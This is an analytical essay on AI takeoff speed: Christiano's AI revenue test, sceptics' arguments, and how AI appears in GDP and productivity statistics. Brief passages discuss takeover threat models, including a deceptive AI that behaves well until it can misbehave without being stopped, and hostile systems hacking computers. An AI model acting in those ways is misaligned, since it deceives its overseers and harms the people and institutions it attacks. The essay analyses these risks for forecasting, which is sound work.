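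The leading advocate of slow takeoff now gives his own growth test roughly even odds of being met. His broader expectation has changed less. Even if takeoff were slightly too fast to meet the test, AI would still be a huge and visible industry before the economy doubled in a year, and growth would probably still rise well above normal. For example, with fourfold growth in AI output, the additive model gives world growth of about 33 percent in the year before the doubling year.

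### The revenue test

Christiano wanted evidence that would come well before world growth changed, so in an online exchange in 2023 he proposed a test based on the revenue of AI companies. On the slow view, general AI systems should bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, defined here as output doubling every year. On the fast view, their revenue should be smaller at that point, but it is unclear by how much. Christiano suggested a range from $10 million, which might come from ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

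That range covers six tenfold steps. If a believer in fast takeoff considers each step equally likely, the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up, so on the fast view there was a one-third chance that explosive growth would have begun before revenue got that far. The fast view therefore gave a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion in an ordinary-looking world, whereas the slow view made it almost certain. Dividing 1 by 2/3 gives a factor of 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, which is four steps up, the fast view had given only a one-third chance, and the factor is 3. For revenue of *R* dollars a year,

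factor in favour of slow takeoff = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ *R*).

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years. Revenue grew faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, its chief financial officer Sarah Friar wrote in a post reported in LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*.

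Annualized or run-rate revenue projects recent sales over a full year. Companies typically multiply the latest month by twelve, as Willison (2026) explains, so the figure says what a company would earn if sales stayed the same. OpenAI's version adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The latest figures for the two companies are:

| Company | Annualized revenue | Date | Basis |
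|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | the company's own disclosure |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | end of November 2026 | unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | close to $50 billion | end of September 2026 | Friar, in an interview |

The Anthropic figure comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and both OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The two companies' combined revenue is about $131 billion a year, which gives a factor of about 3.2 in favor of slow takeoff. Someone who started with even odds on slow and fast takeoff would then put about 76 percent on slow.

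Anthropic and OpenAI count their sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed sources told Mills that a figure of $70 billion for OpenAI, widely reported in September, was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. Christiano had anticipated this kind of problem and suggested that costs might be a more robust measure than revenue because they depend less on which transactions happen inside a firm.

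The choice of revenue figure hardly matters here, because on a logarithmic scale large errors in revenue make small differences. Using $70 billion for OpenAI raises the factor to 3.3. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relies on a single unnamed source, reports $10 billion for OpenAI. Four such quarters would bring in $108 billion, for a factor just above 3. Google and other developers also sell general AI, but even if they doubled the total, the factor would be only 3.8.

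The same sales figures are less favorable to Christiano under his additive model, which depends on how fast AI output grows. Anthropic says its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and an unnamed source in The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* put OpenAI's at $21.4 billion. Their combined revenue has therefore grown more than fourfold in under a year. That growth is above the boundary, so the model predicts a fast takeoff if revenue stands in for AI output and keeps growing at this pace.

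AI companies' revenue may not keep growing at this pace. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140 percent from the first quarter to the second but about 47 percent from the second to the third. Even at the lower rate, it would be 4.7 times as large after a year. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times.

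Suppose combined AI revenue tripled every year from $131 billion, and the rest of the economy grew 3 percent a year from $118 trillion, Mint's figure for world GDP in 2025. World growth would stay below 5 percent for three years, then reach about 8 percent in the fourth and 18 percent in the fifth. AI revenue would equal the rest of the economy after just over six years. Revenue is a rough measure of output, since customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, and AI companies pass some of their revenue on to suppliers.

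### Whether the fast view makes a prediction

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, rejected the revenue test in the same exchange. He thought takeoff would probably be fast, with less than two years between widespread knowledge of how AGI could work and the singularity. But he didn't think today's large language models were an early form of the systems that would cause it, so he argued that a belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about their revenue. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. The half-life isn't evidence against the law, and the law doesn't imply that all possible values are equally likely.

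Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed has to cover more than AGI. If other AI systems transformed the world before anyone built AGI, he would call that a slow takeoff, and AGI would no longer be the main thing to worry about. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that those earlier systems will have a limited impact, below something like $10 trillion a year, which is a prediction about revenue even if they have never put numbers on it.

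Byrnes then described his prediction as a plateau. Language models might become about as important as the internet or the car, then stop gaining importance, without changing how people should think about AGI. Christiano asked where the plateau would be. He saw no principled reason why their impact could reach $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion.

Byrnes also thought that the low end of Christiano's range had never been realistic. The language translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had used poor machine translation since the 1990s, so anyone could have predicted that AI short of AGI would earn at least $1 billion. He argued that passing that mark did not support the slow view, whose controversial prediction was that AI would go on to earn $100 trillion. Christiano disagreed that the achievements behind the revenue had been obvious. He had not assumed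 that training a system to imitate people would let it hold customer support conversations or help software engineers. But he accepted that the upper limit could be $100 trillion, since only revenue of about that size would strictly refute the fast view.

The choice of range affects the result much more than the accounting does. With combined revenue of $131 billion, the factors are:

| Range over which the fast view spreads its prediction | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
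|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1.7 |

Byrnes's objection to the low end is therefore substantial. A person who began at even odds would move to about 68 percent for slow takeoff on the narrowest reading, and to 63 percent on the widest reading if the lower limit were $1 billion. The revenue figures modestly favour Christiano in every row.

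Christiano accepted that someone who is sure of a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion wouldn't have to change their view yet. He also accepted that a person could expect fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems if they believed AGI was so close that other AI had no time to grow large. He was frustrated, however, that advocates of fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky in particular, did not treat growing revenue as evidence. He conceded that it could only ever count against them, just as each uneventful day counts against someone who thinks the world could end at any moment before a certain date, compared with someone who expects it to end on that date.

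Byrnes agreed that the abilities of language models had surprised him and that he should update his views because of them, but he thought the revenue gave him no further reason to. He still mostly expected the models to plateau at assisting skilled people. To replace those people, he thought, an AI would have to keep inventing new concepts and correcting its own inconsistent beliefs without going wrong. He found it plausible that radically superhuman AI would arrive within a couple of years of developers learning how to build such a system.

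Sales so far are compatible with either man's view. The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.11 percent of world GDP and would have to grow nearly eightfold to reach $1 trillion, which would take just under two years if it tripled every year. According to company figures reported in Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Those figures would be possible even if engineers still decided what to build and Claude only typed most of the code.

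## The case that slow growth shows dangerous AI is far off

The world economy is still growing at about its usual pace, which some observers find reassuring. If Christiano is right that growth would rise well before any AI system could take over, each year of ordinary growth is evidence that a takeover isn't close. People can reach the same conclusion without his model by arguing that AI can do great harm only after it is in wide use, and that wide use would raise output.

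Few writers make the whole argument. Several well-known sceptics each defend part of it, and they disagree about how capable AI already is.

### Growth as a benchmark

In a February 2025 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, what the company would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold in four years. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He said people who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect growth on that scale, which he put at 5 to 10 percent a year for rich countries after inflation. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%."

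Nadella reasoned that the industries that use AI would gain the most from it, so its value had to be proven there. Patel pointed out that 10 percent growth in a $100 trillion economy is an extra $10 trillion a year, and asked why Microsoft was investing $80 billion rather than $800 billion. Nadella accepted the arithmetic but said that supply and demand had to meet at some point. Because a company can build data centres on hype, he watched the revenue from customers' use of AI models as a check.

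Nadella's figure is close to Kokotajlo's 9 percent, but he wanted to judge whether AI had become as important as its makers claimed, and his answer to Patel was not about danger. He may also doubt AI's abilities for other reasons. In *Microsoft’s CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn’t believe in AGI*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum interpreted a later interview to mean that Nadella doesn't expect AGI soon.

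Sceptics favour growth as evidence about AI partly because AI benchmarks have obvious weaknesses. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, so developers can train a model on similar tasks, and a model that scores near 100 percent has little room to show further progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that benchmarks predict economic impact poorly even when developers don't game them. Passing a bar exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, which is a small part of a lawyer's job. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan describes a big gap between AI models and useful products.

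A developer can't raise a country's GDP by training on the test questions, as it can with a benchmark score. But GDP can rise for reasons that have little to do with useful AI, since building data centres adds to it whether or not anyone finds a good use for them.

### Danger at the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest account of why AI's effects might arrive slowly. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

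Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Finally the products spread, first among early users and later as people and organisations adapt to them. Benchmarks measure progress at the first stage, while GDP responds mainly to the last. Invention can speed up without the spread of products keeping pace, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit how fast products spread. According to a summary of their essay, they think the use of AI in safety-critical work lags its technical abilities by decades.

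Nadella made a similar point about offices. Before personal computers, multinational companies prepared forecasts by fax and memo. Spreadsheets and email helped when companies changed the whole procedure, and he expects this kind of change to be the hard part of adopting AI.

The argument that slow adoption makes AI safer depends on a distinction between ability and power. An AI system needs access to money, machinery or authority before it can do great harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant that access gradually, after the system has proved reliable in less important work. So a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone let it run a power grid. Their May 2025 post "AGI is not a milestone" has the subtitle "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

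This process would catch a clumsy system more reliably than a deceptive one. The patient AI that Yudkowsky describes, which behaves well until it can misbehave without being stopped, would pass every early trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Their reassurance therefore depends on whether developers can detect deception, and economic statistics don't measure that ability.

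On the normal-technology view, slow growth is also weak evidence about AI's abilities. If adoption takes decades, output will stay on trend for years whether the newest models are mediocre or excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that AI's impact will be slow does not depend on AI being weak.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that even if AI's impacts are gradual at first, it doesn't follow that AI will continue the pattern of past technologies.

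Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If they are wrong, governments that followed their advice could spend the years of ordinary growth preparing for the wrong danger.

### Naam's doubts about an intelligence explosion

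The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is sceptical that AI's abilities will grow suddenly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he asked whether AI that improves itself would soon run away to superintelligence, and estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, each generation of improvement would now set off roughly a tenth to a fifth of the further improvement needed for a chain reaction.

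Naam cites figures OpenAI published on how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the length of task at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was no longer in July than the average for the period.

He compared this with forecasts and benchmarks. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had forecast that the same measure would reach about 11 hours by July 2026, which is 44 times longer. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave about four hours for one of OpenAI's recent models, or 16 times longer. Naam acknowledged that the comparison is rough because OpenAI's research tasks differ from those in the benchmarks. Researchers may also step in when a model would eventually have succeeded alone. Even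 so, a gap that large supports the complaint that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities.

These figures test AI's abilities better than GDP does, because they don't depend on how quickly other firms adopt the technology. Naam drew only a limited conclusion from them and wrote that he "could be wrong." He still expects progress that is extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he thinks AI is already superhuman in a few fields where a computer can check the answers, such as chess and parts of mathematics.

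New evidence soon weakened part of his case. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risk, published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, though people still directed the research.

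Much of the acceleration was invisible to outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, concedes that, judging only by publicly released models, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders can't check them. The economics blogger Noah Smith points out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that METR relied on Anthropic's own index of ability and on nonpublic data.

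AI could double the pace of research and then run into diminishing returns, so a doubling doesn't refute Naam's claim about the feedback loop. In October, Naam had argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many more AI systems in parallel lets them solve problems faster but adds much less to their ability to solve harder ones.

Smith doubts the answer matters as much as both sides think. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the present steady rate, with or without an explosion. If so, people would still have to deal with very powerful systems even if Naam is right about self-improvement.

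### Whether danger needs wide deployment

Slow growth suggests that dangerous AI is far off only if AI must be widely deployed before it can act dangerously, and only if deployment that wide would raise output enough for statisticians to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the first premise with an argument about power, and Tom Reed (2026) supports it with one about how AI learns. In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, he doubts that companies could produce a broadly superintelligent system by automating AI research inside a data centre. He argues that a system needs a supply of real problems to become good at solving them, and that it can get them only through slow, costly experience in the world. If he is right, the most dangerous systems would first have to spend years working in the economy.

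Reed's argument is about superintelligence across all fields. An AI that was exceptional only at hacking or persuasion might be dangerous much sooner, and it could practise on many computer security problems entirely within a data centre. AI could also gain wide experience without producing much economic output. A company could learn from millions of customers while its sales were a tiny fraction of GDP, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's still are.

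People who reject the first premise think that a few systems with network access could be enough. Kokotajlo's scenarios include an AI that is too expensive for ordinary work but still outmanoeuvres its opponents. METR's investigation gives a real example of very limited deployment having large effects, since the models that sped up Anthropic's research had not been released to customers. Autonomous AI agents also caused several hacking incidents in 2026, although AI had not transformed the economy. None of those incidents was a takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that breaking into a computer is much easier than holding power against governments that want it back.

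The obstacles that slow AI's spread through the economy, such as the regulations Yudkowsky pointed to, may do little to slow a hostile system. For example, a building code that keeps an AI from putting up houses won't stop it from stealing passwords.

The second premise is also doubtful. If AI added output worth 1 percent of world GDP over three years, annual world growth would rise from 3 percent to about 3.3 percent, which is well within its normal variation. Yet 1 percent of world GDP is about $1.2 trillion, roughly nine times the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. AI could be in use at most banks, utilities and ministries before anyone could detect its effect on growth.

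Slow growth offers limited reassurance, even to someone who accepts both premises. In Christiano's additive model, a year of ordinary growth could mean that the economic explosion is at least five years away, or only two, depending on how fast AI output grows.

### The lag between technology and productivity

Finally, the sceptics point out that general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers, which many industries can use and adapt, have usually taken a long time to raise productivity.

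In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the history of the electric dynamo to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories did not rise sharply until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and move into lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant rebuilding factories, which few owners would do while the old ones still ran.

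New technology can lower productivity at first. In their textbook *The Economics of Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain that restructuring around a general-purpose technology is costly, so output, productivity and employment may all fall before they rise. Suppose ten workers in a firm of 100 spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. The other 90 produce 90 percent of the usual output, and measured productivity falls 10 percent because the statistics count the ten workers' hours but not the value of the new procedures. If all 100 then return to their usual work and produce 20 percent more than before the redesign, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

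In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth took about another decade to pick up, as Stephen Messer recounts in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026). Messer expects AI to need five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. He founded an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in optimism, and his estimate assumes that each new technology spreads faster than the last.

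Smith suggests another reason why an important technology might never produce a smooth rise in GDP. Firms adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that line of work then rises very quickly for a short time. If an industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy doubles its output in two years, national growth is only about half a percentage point higher during those years and then falls back. National growth would clearly accelerate only if many such bursts came at once.

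This history makes slow growth easier to explain, but it also undermines growth as a test of AI. If a technology takes decades to affect output, growth can't promptly show what the technology can do. The lag also supports Kokotajlo's argument that a dangerous system could appear before growth rises.

Early growth figures look much the same for an important technology as for a disappointing one. Suppose an important technology has a 90 percent chance of leaving growth unchanged for its first five years, and a disappointing one is certain to leave it unchanged. Someone who began with even odds should still give the technology a 47 percent chance of being important after five years of unchanged growth. If an important technology has only a 30 percent chance of leaving growth unchanged for fifteen years, the probability after fifteen such years drops to 23 percent. These probabilities concern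 economic importance, so an AI that was no use to most businesses but unusually good at breaking into computers would count as disappointing, and it could still be dangerous.

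## How AI activity shows up in economic statistics, and what they show so far

A dollar spent on AI can add a dollar to a country's GDP or nothing, depending on who spends it, what it buys and where the product was made. The rules for calculating GDP are mostly sensible, but they make useful AI hard to see in the statistics. They can also make AI appear to be speeding up the economy when firms have barely begun to use it.

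### Following a dollar of AI spending

Measured by spending, GDP is a sum:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy. Investment is mainly what firms spend on things that last, such as buildings, machines and software. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms include goods made abroad.

Suppose a US cloud company builds a data centre for $100 million, spending $70 million on servers from Taiwan and $30 million on a building put up by American contractors. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $70 million, so US GDP rises by $30 million. The other $70 million appears in the GDP of Taiwan and its suppliers. World output, which forecasters such as Christiano and Kokotajlo use for their markers, rises by the full $100 million. An extra $500 billion of data centres would still add only about 0.4 percent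 to a world output of $118 trillion, and spending would have to rise by another $500 billion the next year to add as much again.

When a firm pays to use an AI model, the payment usually doesn't add to GDP directly. For example, suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million a year from preparing households' tax returns and starts paying an AI company $20,000 a year. Households still spend $1 million on tax returns, and that is the only final sale, so GDP stays the same. The AI company contributes $20,000 more to GDP and the accounting firm $20,000 less. Economists call the AI an intermediate input, like the flour a bakery uses to make bread.

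GDP changes only if the firm does something new with the AI. With the same staff, it might prepare 10 percent more returns at the same price, which adds $100,000 to GDP. Or it might prepare the same number of returns in 10 percent fewer hours. Labour productivity then rises immediately, but GDP rises only when the people who used to work those hours produce something else.

| AI activity | First effect on US GDP |
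|---|---|
| A US firm imports chips for a data centre | None, because investment and imports cancel out |
| US contractors put up the building | Close to the full cost, as investment |
| An American household subscribes to a US chatbot | Close to the full price, as consumption |
| A US firm subscribes to the same chatbot | None, until the firm produces more |
| A foreign firm subscribes to it | Close to the full price, as exports |
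| People use a free chatbot | None |
| A US AI company develops a new model | Counts as investment, like other research |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is about 0.11 percent of world GDP, but this measures only the size of the two companies. They may have increased world GDP by much less than 0.11 percent, if their customers have gained little so far, or by many times more.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

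US firms are spending heavily on hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to the first official estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Spending on all business equipment grew at 21.8 percent, the fastest pace since 2020, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Annual rates show how much spending would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so 37.4 percent means growth of about 8.3 percent in three months.

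Much of this hardware was imported. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted. The investment figure leaves out data-centre buildings, but according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), including them for the years with data would not change the overall result. The comparison is rough because the imports also include household computers and chips for other products.

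In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) reached a similar conclusion by using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, to simulate the economy with and without the data centres. In his simulation, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total. The rise in share prices that came with it roughly doubled the effect, to 0.6 percent, and the two together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman describes this as the result of one model. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

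Rising share prices can add to GDP growth because people spend more when they feel richer. Bigot and Espic (2026), cited by Econbrowser, estimate that people spend about 2.7 cents more for each dollar of added share wealth. On that basis, rising share prices accounted for about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Only part of the rise in share prices came from AI, but investors' hopes for AI can raise measured growth before AI has made any firm more efficient.

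Such demand probably can't produce the growth rates that forecasters treat as a marker. Furman points out that the Federal Reserve already considered the economy to be at full employment, with inflation above its target. When AI companies and shareholders spend more, the central bank raises interest rates, and other spending falls. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter and has dropped in six of the last seven quarters. Sustained growth of 9 percent a year would require a large increase in what the economy can produce, which has to come from people and machines using AI.

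The building boom can also end without any change in AI's abilities. Furman expects a reversal to undo the GDP gains faster than they arrived. Econbrowser expects a fall in AI shares to slow consumption growth but not, by itself, to shrink the economy. AI shares were already falling by late November 2026. A slowdown that followed would be strong evidence about investors' confidence but no evidence about whether a developer's newest system was dangerous.

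### Work that the accounts leave out

Growth from using AI is harder to measure, partly because of the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute the dip to investment that statisticians don't record, such as new procedures that a firm's staff develop. Statisticians do record server purchases as investment. They also record an AI company's work on a new model, because the international rules for national accounts have treated research and development as investment since 2008.

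The error in measured growth depends on how fast this hidden investment is changing. If firms raise their spending on reorganising from 1 percent to 3 percent of the economy's potential output over two years, measured growth is about one percentage point a year too low during that time. If they keep spending 3 percent, measured growth becomes accurate again, though measured output is still 3 percent too low. If the spending later falls back to 1 percent, measured growth is too high while it falls.

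Measured TFP is also too high. The new procedures help the firm produce more, but nobody counted them as capital, so the TFP formula treats the extra output as unexplained efficiency. A productivity boom in the statistics could therefore reflect work that firms did years earlier.

Much of that work is probably still to come in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that AI use is growing quickly among firms, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. An observer can't tell from flat productivity whether those firms are preparing to use AI or ignoring it.

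### The price problem

Statisticians calculate real growth by dividing spending by prices, and AI makes prices hard to define. If software companies add AI assistants to their programs and charge 10 percent more, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase pays for a better product. Real software output stays the same if they treat the whole increase as inflation and rises by 10 percent if they treat it all as improvement. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have been rising and that AI features may be part of the reason.

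Third-quarter growth shows how much can depend on such decisions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, first put growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent and raised it to 4.3 percent four weeks later. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had revised its software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), BEA also raised its estimate of growth before adjusting for inflation from 5.6 to 6.2 percent. About 0.6 points of the revision therefore came from higher spending, and about 0.3 came from lower price growth, meaning statisticians had concluded that the same money bought more.

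Even with perfect price data, measured growth can stay modest while AI improves without limit. In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, half providing digital services and half providing care, such as nursing and childcare. Each worker produces one unit a year and earns the same wage, and households always want equal amounts of the two goods. AI then makes digital workers 10 times as productive, later 100 times, and then 1,000 times. Workers move into care so that the economy still produces equal amounts of both.

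| Output per digital worker | Workers in care | Units of each good | Rise in total output since the previous row | Share of spending on digital services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | | 50 percent |
| 10 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 82 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 8.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles output, and the next two barely change it. Output cannot rise above 100 units of each good, twice the starting amount, however good the AI becomes, because care still takes a person's time. Digital services also become so cheap that they almost disappear from household spending. Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, so further progress in digital services adds little to measured growth.

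The result depends on people wanting the two goods in fixed proportions. If they instead kept spending half their money on digital services however cheap these became, each tenfold improvement would multiply measured output by about 3.2, with no limit. Actual behavior is probably somewhere between these two cases. People have bought far more computing as it got cheaper, but few would give up a nurse's care for more digital services.

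Robots that could do the care work would remove this limit, but measured growth could still look ordinary. Each year, AI might make the previous year's products almost free and invent new ones that start out scarce and expensive. People would shift their spending to the new products, so the enormous output of the old ones would carry little weight in the figures. The new products would have no earlier price to compare with, so statisticians could record their growth only after they appeared. The economists Korinek and McKelvey cite an older case of this problem. A 1999 study by Hausman found that official figures had overstated the yearly change in telephone prices by about 2.3 percentage points because agencies had been slow to include mobile phones.

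The price problem matters for takeover because AI first makes digital work cheap, including writing, persuading, programming and breaking into computers. Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios need little else, so nursing and construction can hold back measured growth without hindering those scenarios.

### An attempt to measure AI on its own terms

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure how fast AI output is growing, separately from its effect on GDP. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his academic roles.

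One estimate of the value of AI computing in the US starts with projections of how much power the country's AI data centres use. It uses the power needs of each type of chip to convert these projections into hours of chip use, then multiplies the hours by the price of renting that type of chip. The result is $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. A separate estimate from chip sales broadly agrees after adjusting for the difference in countries covered. The physical amount of computing more than tripled each year, growing faster than spending because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

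Korinek and McKelvey then adjusted for quality. They assumed that computing was split evenly between serving customers and developing new models, because companies don't publish the division. For customer use, they tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on benchmarks. The price of processing a given amount of text fell by about 97 percent a year. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so they estimated that the price of a given piece of work fell by 94 percent. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI work as a year earlier. Spending also grew about 2.4-fold, and multiplying the two gives output growth of about 39-fold a year. For model development, they used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by two-thirds a year, which gave roughly ninefold growth.

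To turn this into an "AI GDP", they imagined that every data centre and AI laboratory stood on an island that bought its electricity and labour from the rest of the economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys in. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

109.6 (model development) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (labour) ≈ 251

The figure for AI services is assumed to be 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. The roughly $250 billion is close to the revenue of US passenger airlines and a little under 1 percent of US GDP. It grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025. With the quality adjustment, growth was about 2,600 percent in 2024 and slightly higher in 2025.

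Valued at 2023 prices, the AI GDP of 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, roughly as much as the whole US economy produces in a year. The gains from AI were smaller than that, because customers would have bought far less AI output at 2023 prices. The blog Conversable Economist makes the general point that adjusting for quality measures what producers make, while the value of that output depends on buyers, who may gain little from extra speed and power beyond a certain level.

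Korinek and McKelvey largely agree. They describe their measure as one of productive capacity and accept that ordinary GDP correctly shows how modestly AI has changed people's economic welfare so far. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how well benchmark scores translate into economic value. They calculated an upper limit by assuming that every improvement in quality passed fully through to final output. Under that assumption, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Growth would still have been well below 9 percent, though the upper limit doubled in a year.

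This index of AI capacity seems closer than GDP to the abilities that could make AI dangerous, but it mostly tracks how cheaply developers can supply a given level of ability. A better model's price enters the index only in the month after the model appears, so the index doesn't include the jump in ability. If mediocre AI became 16 times cheaper in a year, the index could look much the same whether or not a company also built its first dangerous system that year.

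In the policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) expect GDP and AI capacity to move together eventually. So far, each model has competed mainly with earlier models, and the price of AI has fallen almost as fast as its output has risen. Semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades and remained a small part of GDP. Once AI can replace workers directly, its price might instead settle closer to their wages. Growth in capacity could then show up in GDP quickly, and a central bank that relied on the usual statistics could be caught unprepared. If Korinek and McKelvey are right, economic figures might change little for years and then change abruptly. They urge agencies to start separate accounts for AI now.

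### Output and productivity in 2026

The latest US economic figures are strong but not unusual. The BEA release gives output, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports BLS figures for productivity, hours and the labour share.

| US measure | Reading | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 4.3 percent annual rate | third quarter of 2026 |
| Real GDP | 2.2 percent annual rate | second quarter of 2026 |
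| Labour productivity | 3.6 percent annual rate | third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour productivity | 2.1 percent | year to third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 percent a year | since late 2019 |
| Labour productivity | 1.5 percent a year | 2007 to 2019 |
| Hours worked | 0.1 percent annual rate | third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share | 53.0 percent | third quarter of 2026 |

The productivity and labour share figures cover businesses outside farming. BLS published them before BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter output, so the next productivity estimate will probably be higher.

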